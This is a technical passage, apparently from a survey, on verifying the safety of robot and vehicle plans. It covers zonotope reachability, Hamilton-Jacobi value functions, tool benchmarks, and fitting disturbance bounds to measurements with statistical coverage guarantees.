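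For an obstacle with several flat sides, the checker solves a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers handle efficiently. It looks for values of β that place a point of the zonotope inside the obstacle, and the set is clear if no such values exist. The checker first has to cut an obstacle with dents or holes into convex pieces. For a car, it also has to enlarge the set of positions to cover the car's body in every direction the car might be facing.

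Huang and colleagues use a simpler test that compares the distance from the set's centre to the obstacle with the distance from the centre to the set's farthest point. This test is sound but looser. The octagon's farthest point lies 2.67 from its centre, so the test would fail for the wall at 2.5, although the octagon doesn't reach it.

### The whole check

The checker takes as input the set X0 of possible starting states, the plan u(0), ..., u(N−1), the nominal model f with bounds on its second derivatives, the disturbance set W, the unsafe set U and a maximum zonotope order.

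1. Set S(0) to a zonotope that contains X0. Reject the plan if S(0) meets U.
2. For each step k, draw a box around S(k). Reject the plan if this box leaves the region in which W is supposed to hold.
3. Compute the first derivatives at the centre and the remainder bound q over the box. Reject the plan if q is not finite.
4. Compute S(k+1) with the linearisation formula and add W.
5. Reduce the order of S(k+1) if it exceeds the maximum.
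6. For continuous motion, enclose all states between k and k+1. Reject the plan if this enclosure, or S(k+1), meets U.
7. Accept the plan after the last step.

Huang and colleagues prove by induction that their discrete-time version is sound under its assumptions. If S(k) contains the true state, then the set computed from the linearisation, the remainder bound and the model-error bound contains the next state, and order reduction only enlarges that set. When their program declines a plan, it also records whether the set came too close to the obstacle or left the region where the model's error bound applies.

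With n state variables and a maximum order of p, multiplying the generators by the matrix J takes about pn³ multiplications per step, so doubling n requires about eight times as many. The total grows in proportion to the number of steps. An interval step takes only about n² multiplications. Bounding the remainder may require bounds on about n³/2 second derivatives, although many of them are zero in most models. Splitting the starting set adds computation that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates split.

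When the model is linear and the unsafe set is a wall, the checker can avoid storing generators or reducing a zonotope's order. The largest value of a·x over MⁱW equals the largest value of ((Mᵀ)ⁱa)·w over W, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. The checker can therefore carry the vector (Mᵀ)ⁱa from step to step and add up these largest values. Each step takes about n² multiplications, or far fewer if most entries of M are zero.

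### Shapes that zonotopes cannot represent

Every zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre. When a spacecraft switches controllers 100 m from its target, the checker has to keep only the part of the reachable set that has crossed that boundary. If the set is a zonotope, the part that remains is usually not symmetric and therefore not a zonotope.

A constrained zonotope solves this by also requiring the βs to satisfy a set of linear equations. It can represent any bounded convex shape with flat sides, and CORA uses it to handle the spacecraft's switch.

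A polynomial zonotope multiplies its generators by products and powers of the βs, so it can represent curved and non-convex shapes. For example, the points (x, x²) for x between −1 and 1 form a curve with no area. Intervals enclose this curve in a box of area 2, while a polynomial zonotope represents it exactly as β(1, 0) + β²(0, 1). However, tests on polynomial zonotopes are harder. According to Althoff, CORA can check only approximately whether a point lies in one.

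| Set | Shapes | Tightness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Upright boxes | Suffers from wrapping at every turn | Lowest; tests only compare bounds |
| Zonotope | Symmetric and convex | Exact for linear models until order reduction | Grows with the order; obstacle tests may need a linear program |
| Constrained zonotope | Any bounded convex shape with flat sides | Also exact when cut by a flat boundary | Equations pile up along with generators; tests need a linear program |
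| Polynomial zonotope | Also curved and non-convex | Also exact for polynomial models until order reduction | Highest; tests are approximate |

Curved sets take extra computation, which is worthwhile when the starting set is large. One nonlinear benchmark models enzyme activity with seven variables. For this benchmark, Geretti and colleagues list the running time and the final width of one variable for three starting sets. JuliaReach uses Taylor models, which pair a polynomial with an interval remainder. DynIbex combines guaranteed numerical integration with affine arithmetic, which is closely related to zonotopes.

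| Starting half-width | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.3 s, width 0.004 | 12 s, width 0.01 | 1.1 s, width 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 17 s, width 0.042 | 29 s, width 0.40 | 0.7 s, width 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 248 s, width 0.060 | 1,820 s, width 2.07 | 0.9 s, width 0.031 |

CORA linearised the model for the two smaller sets and used a polynomial approximation for the largest. DynIbex split the largest set 64 times. JuliaReach used polynomials to handle all three sets in about a second. The tools' developers chose many of the settings for each problem, so a newcomer might wait longer for results.

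### How fast are the tools?

Reachable sets can be computed even for very large linear models. Althoff and colleagues generated random systems that the developers had not seen in advance, with unsafe sets placed close to the reachable sets. CORA solved the system with 10 state variables in 5.7 seconds, the one with 100 in 37 seconds and the one with 5,000 in 27 seconds. It uses a different algorithm for the largest systems, which partly explains why the time doesn't rise steadily with the dimension. These systems were also fairly easy for the method, because their dynamics damp out every deviation. JuliaReach gave no result for the random systems with 500 or more variables. On a model of heat flow with 125,000 variables and no disturbances, CORA needed about 20 minutes.

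Nonlinear models are much harder. Only CORA completed a benchmark with 15 differential and 27 algebraic equations that models a power grid recovering from a fault, and it took 299 seconds. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, judged the results of CORA, JuliaReach and DynIbex repeatable.

The nonlinear benchmark closest to a plan check is a car that follows a reference trajectory through traffic. The car and its reference together have ten state variables, and disturbances act on steering and acceleration. The tools had to show that the car avoids all obstacles and road edges and that its controller stays within its limits. CORA verified the plan in 152 seconds with conservative linearisation and a zonotope order of 20. DynIbex took 573 seconds and JuliaReach 32, not counting the time to prepare data and process results.

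JuliaReach was faster, but it solved a different problem because it doesn't support disturbances that change over time. It treated them as unknown constants, which leaves out a wind that swings from side to side. Althoff deliberately makes the same restriction elsewhere to under-approximate the reachable set of a linear system. Allowing disturbances to vary can take much more computing time. In a linear benchmark with 2,000 variables, a beam under an uncertain load, JuliaReach took 3.7 seconds when the load was constant and 869 seconds when it could vary. CORA's time rose from 37 to 68 seconds.

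## How does Hamilton-Jacobi analysis find the states from which safety can be kept?

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis works backwards from the unsafe set to find the states from which a bounded disturbance can force the system into that set whatever the controller does. For every other state, it also gives a control that keeps the system out. Interval and zonotope checks instead start from a plan and compute where the system could end up. If the result touches the unsafe set, the plan fails the check, even though some other response might have kept the system safe.

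*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The unsafe set contains all positions in which they are closer than that. The analysis treats the second aircraft as the disturbance and finds the states from which the first cannot guarantee the five-mile separation, even with its best manoeuvre.

### Braking in front of a wall

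Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². A disturbance, such as a downhill slope, can push it forward with up to D m/s². In the worst case the car slows at only 5 − D m/s², so from speed v it needs v² / (2(5 − D)) metres to stop.

| Largest push D (m/s²) | Stopping distance | Stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m | 2 s |
| 1 | 12.5 m | 2.5 s |
| 2 | 16.7 m | 3.3 s |
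| 4 | 50 m | 10 s |
| 5 | No distance suffices | Never stops |

A car 14 m from the wall can therefore always stop in time if D is 1, but not if D is 2. This holds whatever plan the car was following, because the calculation uses only its position, its speed and the bound on the push.

### The value function and its sign

The world model in continuous time is dx/dt = f(x, u, w), where u is the control and w is a disturbance from the bounded set W. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the unsafe set, with negative values inside it. For the car, l is the gap to the wall. The score of a run from time t to the end of the horizon T is the smallest value of l along the way. Using the smallest value rather than the last means a car that drives through an obstacle and out the other side still counts as unsafe.

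The control tries to make this score as large as possible, and the disturbance tries to make it as small as possible. The value function is the score when both play as well as they can:

V(x, t) = inf over disturbance strategies, sup over controls, of the smallest l(x(τ)) for τ between t and T.

If V is positive at a state, some control keeps the system out of the unsafe set against every disturbance in W. The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, from which the disturbance can force the system into the unsafe set.

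With a long enough horizon, the car with gap s and speed v has

V = s − v² / 2(5 − D).

For D = 2, a speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 20 m, V is 3.3 m, which is the closest the car can come to the wall if it brakes correctly. At a gap of 15 m, V is −1.7 m.

If the horizon is too short, V can show unsafe states as safe. In one second of braking with D = 2, the car travels 8.5 m, so a one-second analysis would count a gap of 9 m as safe even though the car would crash moments later. Engineers therefore usually extend the horizon until V stops changing. For D = 5, V never stops changing, because the car travels another 10 m with each further second.

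### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality

To compute V, a solver starts at the end of the horizon, where V equals l, and steps backwards in time. For a short step h,

V(x, t) = min { l(x), maxᵤ min_w V(x + h f(x, u, w), t + h) }.

The worst clearance from now on is either the present clearance or the worst one still to come, whichever is smaller. As h shrinks to zero, this becomes

min { ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

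H(x, ∇V) = maxᵤ min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w).

Here ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves, and H, the Hamiltonian, is that rate when both sides play optimally. Neither term in the braces can be negative, and at least one must be zero. Where the first term is zero, V stays constant along the optimal run because the closest approach is still ahead. Where the second term is zero, the system is at its closest approach.

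The car's formula satisfies this. Its gap changes at the rate −v and its speed at the rate −u + w, so

∇V · f = −v + v(u − w) / (5 − D).

The best control is u = 5 and the worst disturbance is w = D, which makes H zero. V does not depend on time, so the first term is zero, and l − V is the stopping distance, which is never negative. The control to use is the u that attains the maximum in H, which for the car is full braking.

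### Who may react to whom

The Hamiltonian takes the minimum over disturbances after the control is fixed. Like the opponent Bertsekas and Rhodes imagined, the disturbance can respond to the control at the same instant, but not to future controls. The control depends on the current state, so it can correct for all the disturbance's past effects.

The order of choice doesn't matter for the car, because braking and push add up. It matters when the effect of one choice depends on the other. Suppose a car and a pedestrian each choose left or right, and the clearance grows by 1 m/s if they choose different sides and shrinks by 1 m/s if they choose the same one. The clearance shrinks if the pedestrian can respond to the car's choice, and grows if the car can respond to the pedestrian's. It is more cautious to let the disturbance, here the pedestrian, respond.

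Allowing the control to react at all makes a larger difference. Suppose a cart is in the middle of a corridor 2 m wide, with a draught that pushes it sideways at up to 0.2 m/s in either direction and a motor that can move it sideways at up to 0.3 m/s. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis finds every position inside the corridor safe, because the motor can always overcome the draught. But any motor commands fixed in advance fail a forward check that runs for more than 5 seconds, since the range of possible positions widens by 0.4 m every second. If the draught can reach 0.4 m/s, fixed commands still fail, but so does every controller, because the draught can push the cart from the middle to a wall in 10 seconds even with the motor at full speed against it. The value function distinguishes these two cases directly, whereas a forward check finds a successful controller only if someone proposes one.

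### Checking that an escape remains

A checker can test whether the value function V is positive at each state the plan passes through. A positive value means a fallback still exists from that state. However, disturbances will move the real system away from its planned states, so the checker has to test V over the whole forward reachable set at each step, or at the measured state as the plan runs.

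Testing the measured state gives a least-restrictive filter, which lets any controller drive the system while V is positive and switches to the safe control when V reaches zero. Borquez (2026) points out in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* that the filter's safety guarantee assumes the switch can happen at any instant, while real controllers update at intervals. For the car with D = 2 and an update every 0.2 seconds, V is 0.3 m at a gap of 17 m and a speed of 10 m/s, so the filter does not intervene. If the car coasts, the gap is 15 m at the next update, and stopping in time is no longer guaranteed.

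To fix this, Borquez computes a second tube around the first. It contains every state from which the system could enter the first tube within one interval if the control and the disturbance both pushed it that way. For the car with its engine off, the worst interval adds 2.04 m of travel and raises the speed to 10.4 m/s, so the filter has to brake at 20.1 m instead of 16.7 m. In a simulated run with a small robot and updates every 0.2 seconds, the filter based on the original tube reacted too late and the robot hit an obstacle. The robot avoided the obstacle when the filter used the expanded tube.

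### Clearing obstacles by a tracking-error bound

The tube depends on where the obstacles are, so the solver has to run again whenever the system discovers a new one. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017) avoided this in *FaSTrack* by computing how far a vehicle can stray from its plan, which does not depend on the obstacles. They demonstrated the method on a quadrotor model with ten state variables following a path planned in three dimensions. In a longer paper, also titled *FaSTrack*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) added proofs and bounds that grow over time.

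The method uses a simple planning model to make plans and a more detailed tracking model to represent the real vehicle and its disturbances. In Chen and colleagues' running example, the planning model is a car with a position, a heading and a constant speed of 0.1. The tracking model adds a variable speed and turn rate, which the controls can change only gradually, and disturbances of up to 0.02 on the motion in each direction.

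The solver then computes the solution to a game over the difference between the two states. The vehicle's control minimizes the largest distance between them, while the planning model and the disturbance maximize it. The tracking-error bound is the smallest distance that the vehicle can guarantee. It holds throughout the plan because the value function gives the largest error over the whole horizon, and the largest error over the remaining part cannot exceed that.

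A vehicle on a straight track illustrates how the bound is calculated. Suppose the planner treats the vehicle as a point that moves at up to 1 m/s and can reverse instantly. The real vehicle accelerates or brakes at up to 5 m/s², and a disturbance can reduce this by 1 m/s². When the point reverses at full speed, the vehicle is moving at 2 m/s relative to it. Cancelling this difference at the remaining 4 m/s² takes 0.5 seconds, during which the vehicle moves 0.5 m relative to the point. The vehicle does best by trailing the point by 0.25 m, so that it ends up 0.25 m away on the other side. The bound is therefore 0.25 m. It grows with the square of the planning speed, so planning at 2 m/s would require 1 m.

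During operation, the checker enlarges every obstacle by this bound and accepts any path of the planning model that clears the enlarged obstacles. The vehicle may use any tracking controller while it is well within the bound, but must switch to the optimal one when it reaches the edge. If the planning model can outrun the vehicle, no fixed bound exists, so Chen and colleagues compute a bound that grows with time, as they do for a quadrotor model with eight state variables.

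Both the escape test and FaSTrack do the heavy computation before the journey, leaving only table look-ups and simple geometry during it. Forward propagation has to run again for each plan, but its sets fit the particular manoeuvre. FaSTrack's bound assumes that the planning model always moves to maximise its distance from the vehicle, which no real planner does. A plan to creep straight ahead therefore gets the same margin as one that keeps reversing at full speed. Althoff and Dolan's objection to fixed margins still applies, although this margin comes with a proof.

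### What the grid costs

The standard solvers store V at the points of a grid over the state space. With 100 points per axis and four bytes per point, three state variables need 4 megabytes and six need 4 terabytes. Chen and colleagues note that computing the solution approaches real-time speed only for systems with one or two variables. The solver also introduces some error by estimating the gradient of V from neighbouring grid points, so Chen and colleagues add a small allowance to their bound.

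In low dimensions, Hamilton-Jacobi analysis on a grid is fast and gives tight results. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compared a grid solver with NNV 2.0, a verification tool that propagates sets, on a rover with three state variables and a neural-network controller. NNV's backward tube was 1.9 times as large as the grid solver's for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid solver took 27 seconds on one graphics card, including the time to bound the network's outputs. The comparison probably overstates the weakness of set propagation, because NNV's documented procedure draws a box around the set after every step, which reintroduces the wrapping effect. The test also suits the grid solver, since grids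 work best with few state variables.

Some larger systems split into parts that a solver can handle separately. Bansal and colleagues describe a decomposition that made it possible to compute tubes for a quadrotor model with ten variables. When the parts do not separate cleanly, the solver can treat the missing variables as disturbances, which keeps the result safe but makes it more conservative. For linear systems, a formula gives V at a single state without a grid.

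### Neural value functions and lost soundness

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V from a state and a time. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) explains that training needs no known solutions. Training picks random states and times, measures how far the network violates the variational inequality there, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. Memory and training time depend mainly on how complicated V is rather than on the number of state variables.

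The network can still violate the equation between the sampled points, and a small violation does not by itself bound the error in V. If the true value at some state is −0.1 and the network returns 0.1, the checker accepts a state from which the disturbance can force a crash.

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, measured both kinds of error when computing the states from which a small robot can reach a safe region in time without hitting an obstacle. On 30 maps with three obstacles, a version of DeepReach missed about 15% of the true set and wrongly included states with a volume of about 0.09% of the true set. Missing states only reduces the usable space, but even this small volume of wrongly included states makes the check unsound.

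Certification is meant to restore the guarantee after training. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray cite work that uses automated logic solvers to bound how much the network violates the equation everywhere, which gives sound outer or inner approximations of the true set. They note that this does not certify the controller derived from the network.

*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) verifies a learned function that scores pairs of states and actions. An optimisation solver searches for violations of two conditions: every pair the function accepts must satisfy the safety constraint, and every accepted action must lead to a state that has another accepted action. If the solver proves that no violation exists, the filter is sound for the model. The paper's network passed on four small benchmarks and kept a useful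 set of safe pairs, while an ordinary network kept none. The benchmarks had only three to six inputs and included no disturbance, so the result does not yet cover the game with a bounded W.

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray settle for a probabilistic guarantee. They draw random states from the set that their network considers safe, simulate the resulting controller without disturbances, and add a known bound on how far disturbances could push the robot off course. If k of N runs fail this stricter test, they certify a failure rate of at most ε with confidence 1 − β when

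P(Bin(N, ε) ≤ k) ≤ β,

where Bin(N, ε) is the number of failures in N independent runs that each fail with probability ε. With no failures, 270 runs are enough for ε = 5% and β = one in a million. They test 30 candidate sets of decreasing size, with a stricter confidence level for each to allow for the repeated testing, and keep the largest that passes.

On 20 random maps, the certified sets covered about 78% of the true set, and every certified state was recoverable. In a separate test of 4,000 runs with random disturbances, two failed to reach the safe region within 8 seconds and none collided. The certificate applies to a state drawn uniformly from the certified set, but a planner doesn't choose states uniformly. If it often chooses states near the edge, where errors seem most likely, its failure rate could exceed 5% without contradicting the certificate.

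### When the system does not know its own state

The standard game assumes that the controller knows the state exactly. If the car's sensors may overstate the gap by 1 m and understate the speed by 0.5 m/s, then at a measured 10 m/s with D = 2 it has to brake when the measured gap is 19.4 m. Adding a margin is enough for the car because full braking is the right action wherever the wall is, but a robot that has to decide which way to steer may choose the wrong side because of the same kind of error.

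Lin and colleagues handle this by fixing the controller and treating its estimation error as another disturbance. If the controller is π and the estimate is x + e, the system becomes

dx/dt = f(x, π(x + e), w),

and only the disturbance and the error are left to optimise. They applied this to an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and uses a neural network to read its position from camera images. The analysis proved that it stays on the runway for 20 seconds from its starting state, with error bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors observed on test images. The remaining errors lie outside the containment assumption.

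For a rover that navigates in the dark, 10,000 random simulations from each grid state missed many unsafe states that the game identified. The solver also found specific errors that led to collisions.

Paudel and Borquez keep the controller free and enlarge the state instead, so their value function depends on both the estimate and its covariance, a matrix that describes how uncertain the estimate is. The adversary chooses how far each measurement differs from its predicted value, within a bound that depends on the covariance, and the unsafe set grows with the uncertainty. They tested this in 2,000 simulated quadrotor flights past an obstacle, with an uncertain position and worst-case wind.

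| Filter | Flights with a collision | Mean clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard value function | 70.8% | −0.08 m |
| Standard, with the largest constant margin | 0% | 0.79 m |
| Value function that includes the uncertainty | 0% | 0.49 m |

The last two filters both allow for three standard deviations of uncertainty. With two standard deviations, the constant margin still prevented every collision, at a mean clearance of 0.52 m, while the new method collided in 1.55% of flights. A well-chosen constant margin was therefore about as good on this task, although it intervened somewhat more. The new method had a clearer advantage for a car whose position measurements became less accurate with distance from a beacon. Both methods avoided all collisions, but the constant margin intervened in 49% of time steps and the new method in 29%.

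The guarantee is weaker than in the standard game. If the estimation errors follow a normal distribution with the stated covariance, the system has at least a 98.9% chance of being outside the unsafe set at any given moment. Paudel and Borquez do not bound the probability of staying safe for a whole journey. Over 100 independent moments, the chance of being safe at all of them could be as low as a third. Adding the covariance also raised the quadrotor's state from six variables to nine, which is too many for a grid, so they used DeepReach. The guarantee for the exact value function does not automatically extend to the network they trained.

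## How are disturbance bounds fitted to measurements?

Engineers can often work out part of a disturbance set from physics and specifications. Suppose the cart's wheel may be up to 2% too large or too small, its motor controller stops within 1 cm of the commanded distance, and slack in the gears causes an error of up to 2 cm. In a 1 m move, these errors are at most 2, 1 and 2 cm. They may all point the same way, so W runs from −0.05 to 0.05 m. Engineers can convert limits on forces into disturbance bounds in a similar way. A gust that pushes a drone of at least 1 kg with at most 0.5 N changes the drone's acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s², and so its speed by at most 0.05 m/s in a 0.1-second step.

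Such a calculation covers only the effects listed in it and needs a number for each. In their work on compositional models, Lützow and colleagues study a car brake whose torque is the product of the piston area, the disc's effective radius, the pressure and the friction coefficient. The hardware fixes the area and the radius. At a pressure of 54 bar, an error of 0.05 in the friction coefficient changes the torque by about 200 newton metres. The coefficient varies with temperature, earlier use and water on the disc in ways that are hard to calculate, so its bounds have to come from measurements.

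An older approach, set-membership identification, assumes an error bound and looks for all model parameters consistent with the data. If the bound is too large, too many models remain, and if it is too small, there may be none. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, note that the search often found no consistent parameters for real robot arms. Researchers then had to raise the bound by hand, and they also left out measurements they regarded as outliers.

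Reachset-conformant identification estimates the disturbance bound from recorded runs. In its basic form, it keeps the nominal model and looks for the smallest disturbance set with which the model's reachable sets contain every recorded run. Suppose the cart starts exactly at zero and a recorded run puts it at 1.03, 2.05, 3.14, 4.13 and 5.20 m. With an error bound of e per step, the interval at step k extends ke to either side of the nominal position, k metres. The third position requires the largest bound, so the smallest bound that gives reachset conformance is 0.14 / 3, or about 0.047 m. Trace conformance requires one sequence of errors that reproduces the whole run. Those errors are 0.03, 0.02, 0.09, −0.01 and 0.07 m, so the bound rises to 0.09 m.

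### The linear program

A model with several kinds of disturbance can often explain the same measurement in more than one way. ConfID, the method that Lützow and colleagues propose for fitting uncertainty sets, uses a linear program to choose among these explanations.

W is a zonotope centred at zero. The engineer first picks its generators g₁, ..., gₚ, for instance one for each kind of disturbance. The unknowns are their nonnegative scaling factors α₁, ..., αₚ. Each coefficient βⱼ can lie between −αⱼ and αⱼ instead of −1 and 1.

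Take a linear model x(k+1) = Mx(k) + Bu(k) + w(k) with output y(k) = Cx(k). Subtracting the nominal prediction from the measured output leaves a deviation d(k), which the disturbances have to explain:

d(k) = CGβ(k−1) + CMGβ(k−2) + ... + CMᵏ⁻¹Gβ(0).

G is the matrix of generators, and β(i) lists the coefficients for step i. The data and the nominal model supply everything except the βs, so these equations are linear in the βs. The limits −α ≤ β(i) ≤ α are also linear. Errors in the starting state and the sensors add more terms of the same kind.

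The cost is the size of the reachable sets. At step k, the half-widths of the output set are

(|CG| + |CMG| + ... + |CMᵏ⁻¹G|) α.

Their sum over all outputs and steps is γ₁α₁ + ... + γₚαₚ, with known weights γᵢ. The linear program minimises this sum subject to the equations and limits for every recorded run. It has a solution for any data if the chosen disturbances can shift the measured outputs in every direction.

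In reachset conformance, each step may use its own βs to explain its measurement. Trace conformance, which is stricter, requires all steps of a run to share the same βs and therefore has fewer unknowns. For a pendulum model with ten steps, reachset conformance has 185 unknowns per run and trace conformance has 32. Simulation conformance restarts each step from the measured state and has 30. Fitting a drone model to 200 runs of 20 steps took 98 seconds on average for reachset conformance, 4.8 for trace conformance and 1.2 for simulation conformance.

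The weights influence which disturbance bound the program enlarges to account for an error. For the cart, raising the bound on error per step by 1 cm adds 15 cm to the combined half-widths of the five intervals, while raising the bound on sensor error by 1 cm adds only 5 cm. The program therefore tends to raise the sensor bound when either change would explain the data.

The optimal bounds may attribute errors to the wrong physical causes. In the brake study, Lützow and colleagues allowed six disturbances. The program assigned non-zero bounds to the pressure response and to the pressure and torque readings, but zero to both friction terms, although friction is a primary source of uncertainty in a brake. Every run had a commanded pressure of 54 bar. A friction error changes the torque more at higher pressure, but the bound on the torque reading stays constant, so the fitted set may be too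 small for harder braking.

### Why linearisation needs compensation

ConfID linearises a nonlinear model around the predicted run before solving the linear program. The linearised model then contains the measurements, but the original model may not. Suppose the cart drives 1 m with its heading off by θ radians. It ends up sin θ metres to one side, which linearisation approximates as θ metres. If the measured displacement is 0.5 m, the linear program sets the bound on the heading error to 0.5 radians. With this bound, the original model reaches only 0.479 m, so it does not contain the measurement.

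ConfID therefore adds a disturbance large enough to cancel the linearisation error. The remainder formula used for zonotopes bounds that error by ½ × 0.479 × 0.5², or about 0.06 m. With the added disturbance, the original model's set reaches 0.54 m and contains the measurement. But a standard checker linearises the model again and adds its own 0.06 m, so its set extends to 0.62 m. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge this double counting. Using the linearised model for the check as well would avoid it.

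In tests on a simulated drone, with disturbances scaled from a quarter to four times their normal size, the models with compensation reproduced all the runs used for fitting and about 95% of new ones. Without compensation, the reachset- and trace-conformant models still reproduced about 95% of the fitting runs, because disturbances spread over a whole run can absorb most of the linearisation error. The simulation-conformant model's coverage without compensation fell from about 90% to 70% as the disturbances grew. Compensation made the sets 7% larger for the smallest disturbances and 30% larger for the largest.

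### How many runs are enough?

A set that contains every recorded run may still miss the next one. Suppose the cart has a single error bound, fitted to n runs, and the next run is drawn independently from the same distribution. The next run breaks the bound only if its largest error exceeds that of every earlier run. The probability of this is at most 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the largest error.

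With d scaling factors, at most d runs determine the solution, and removing any other run leaves it unchanged. A new run can fall outside the model only if it would be one of the determining runs among all n + 1. On average over possible data sets, the probability that the model contains a new run, called its coverage, is therefore at least

1 − d / (n + 1).

A particular data set may be unlucky and give lower coverage. Scenario theory, which studies optimisation problems with randomly drawn constraints, bounds this risk. The coverage is at least 1 − ε with a confidence of at least

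1 − P(Bin(n, ε) ≤ d − 1).

The pendulum model has five scaling factors for reachset or trace conformance. With 500 runs, its coverage is at least 95%, with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. Reaching 98% coverage at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

Lützow and colleagues checked both bounds by fitting the pendulum model 2,400 times, each time to between 50 and 200 runs. Coverage was below the 99%-confidence bound in only 5 fits, and the theory permits up to 24. The bounds were cautious partly because, for reachset and trace conformance, an average of only two to three runs determined the solution rather than five.

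More scaling factors let W fit the data more closely but require more runs for the same guaranteed coverage. In the brake study, fitting six factors to six runs guarantees an average coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. Even that guarantee holds only if the nominal model was fitted to other data, but Lützow and colleagues fitted it to the same six runs. They note that useful guarantees would require considerably more tests, although the reachable sets did contain two held-out runs.

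### ConfID on a pendulum, a drone and an industrial robot

For their main comparison, Lützow and colleagues used a simulated pendulum 5% longer than its model, a simulated drone 5% heavier than its model, and recordings of a six-joint KUKA industrial robot. They fitted each model to 200 runs, repeated this for 50 selections of runs, and tested every fit on 100 new runs. Each run lasted only half a second, so the results give little indication of how the models would perform over a longer plan.

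ConfID was compared with a "residual box", which draws a box around the observed prediction errors and rescales it using runs held back for that purpose. The table shows the results for the drone, with set sizes relative to ConfID's reachset-conformant model.

| Relation used for fitting | New output traces reproduced by ConfID's model | Set size, ConfID | Set size, residual box |
|---|---|---|---|
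| Reachset | 0% | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Trace | 97% | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| Simulation | 100% | 1.67 | 1.75 |

Trace conformance made the drone's sets only 1% larger, although it nearly doubled the cart's error bound in the earlier example. This is probably because the drone's model allows a separate sensor error at every step, which can account for sudden jumps. The robot's sets were also about equally large under both relations. For models like these, there seems little reason to settle for reachset conformance, especially since the trace program is usually faster to solve.

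ConfID's coverage also varied less. For the drone's reachset-conformant model, ConfID's coverage was at least 90% for all 50 selections, whereas the residual box's coverage fell below 90% for up to 16. ConfID can use all 200 runs for fitting, while the residual box's guarantee relies on a small group of held-back runs.

The robot was harder to model. Friction in its joints changes so steeply near zero speed that the bound on the linearisation error could diverge over several steps. The bound did diverge for the simulation-conformant models, so their coverage figures over whole runs apply only to the linearised model. For reachset and trace conformance, the researchers left out uncertainty in the motor torques because including it would also have made the bound diverge. They used 7 scaling factors for these two relations and 13 for simulation conformance. Using one factor per disturbance would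 have required at least 24 factors and made the guarantee much weaker.

ConfID finds the smallest sets only for the chosen nominal model and generators, and another choice might give smaller ones.

### What a better nominal model is worth

Liu and colleagues had earlier fitted bounds to a six-joint Schunk robot arm. Its controller cancels the arm's known dynamics, so each joint should behave like a simple mass under a commanded acceleration. The cancellation is imperfect, so the disturbance set has to cover the remaining error. The researchers fitted six versions of the nominal model, some of which included the communication delay or the software that estimates joint speeds.

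On this arm, commands and measurements each arrive one sampling step (4 milliseconds) late. Adding these two delays to the basic model made the fitted reachable sets 8 to 15 times smaller, depending on the joint. If the model omits the delays, W has to cover the resulting error, which two extra lines in the model would remove.

Engineers can also fit unknown parameters of the nominal model together with the bounds, as Lützow and Althoff do. The combined problem is no longer a linear program, so the search may miss the best solution, but any accepted solution must still contain all the recorded runs.

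Liu and colleagues also tried to choose the controller and the bounds together. Often the model was too simple, and the optimisation picked a controller that would have made the real arm unstable. The test runs had not excited the motions that mattered, so the fitted bounds didn't account for them. Their remedy is to run the arm with the new controller, check whether the model contains the new measurements, and refit if it does not. However, a test that provokes unstable motion can damage the arm or injure the operator.

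Their linear program described each reachable set by its flat sides. A zonotope with 50 generators in six dimensions can have more than four million sides, according to a formula given by Lützow and Althoff. Newer methods, including ConfID, work with the generators directly. Tang and Althoff extended the fitting in 2024 to hybrid models, which switch between sets of equations, for tasks in which a robot touches its surroundings.

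### Fitting the parts separately

Fitting a model of a whole system requires runs of the whole system, which may not be available until late in development. Lützow and colleagues prove that engineers can fit models of the parts separately and connect them in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop without losing reachset conformance. In a series connection, the first model's reachable set contains everything the first real part can output. The second model takes that whole set as its input, so its reachable set contains everything the second real part can output. For a system of five parts with four versions each, engineers would analyse 20 part versions instead of 1,024 complete systems.

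The probability that at least one part fails is at most the sum of the parts' failure probabilities, even if failures in different parts are related. If each part's model is fitted to n runs and the parts have d scaling factors in total, the average coverage of the connected model is again at least 1 − d/(n + 1). This requires each part's test runs to use inputs like those it receives in the finished system.

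The theorem for feedback loops requires the model to be conformant for every input sequence. It therefore does not apply to the example of the cart on the oily patch, where adding feedback broke containment, because that model was conformant for only one sequence of moves. The theorem's reachable sets can be very loose, because the proof feeds back every combination of outputs from the successive sets, including combinations that the model cannot produce.

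Connecting the parts this way gives a half-width of 1.70 m after five steps for the cart with K = −0.5, an error bound of 0.1 m and a starting error of up to 0.05 m. Analysing the loop as a whole gives 0.20 m, and the cart without feedback has a half-width of 0.55 m. A tight bound for a feedback loop therefore usually requires a model of the whole loop, like the one for the Volkswagen Passat, or trace-conformant models of its parts.

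In the brake study, Lützow and colleagues modelled the hydraulic unit as a black box, using a small neural network with fitted disturbances added. They fitted a friction model separately and connected the two in series. The combined model contained the measured torques, but its sets were wider than those of a physics-based model of the whole brake. The combined model also had 21 scaling factors, so eight runs were too few for the formula to guarantee any coverage.

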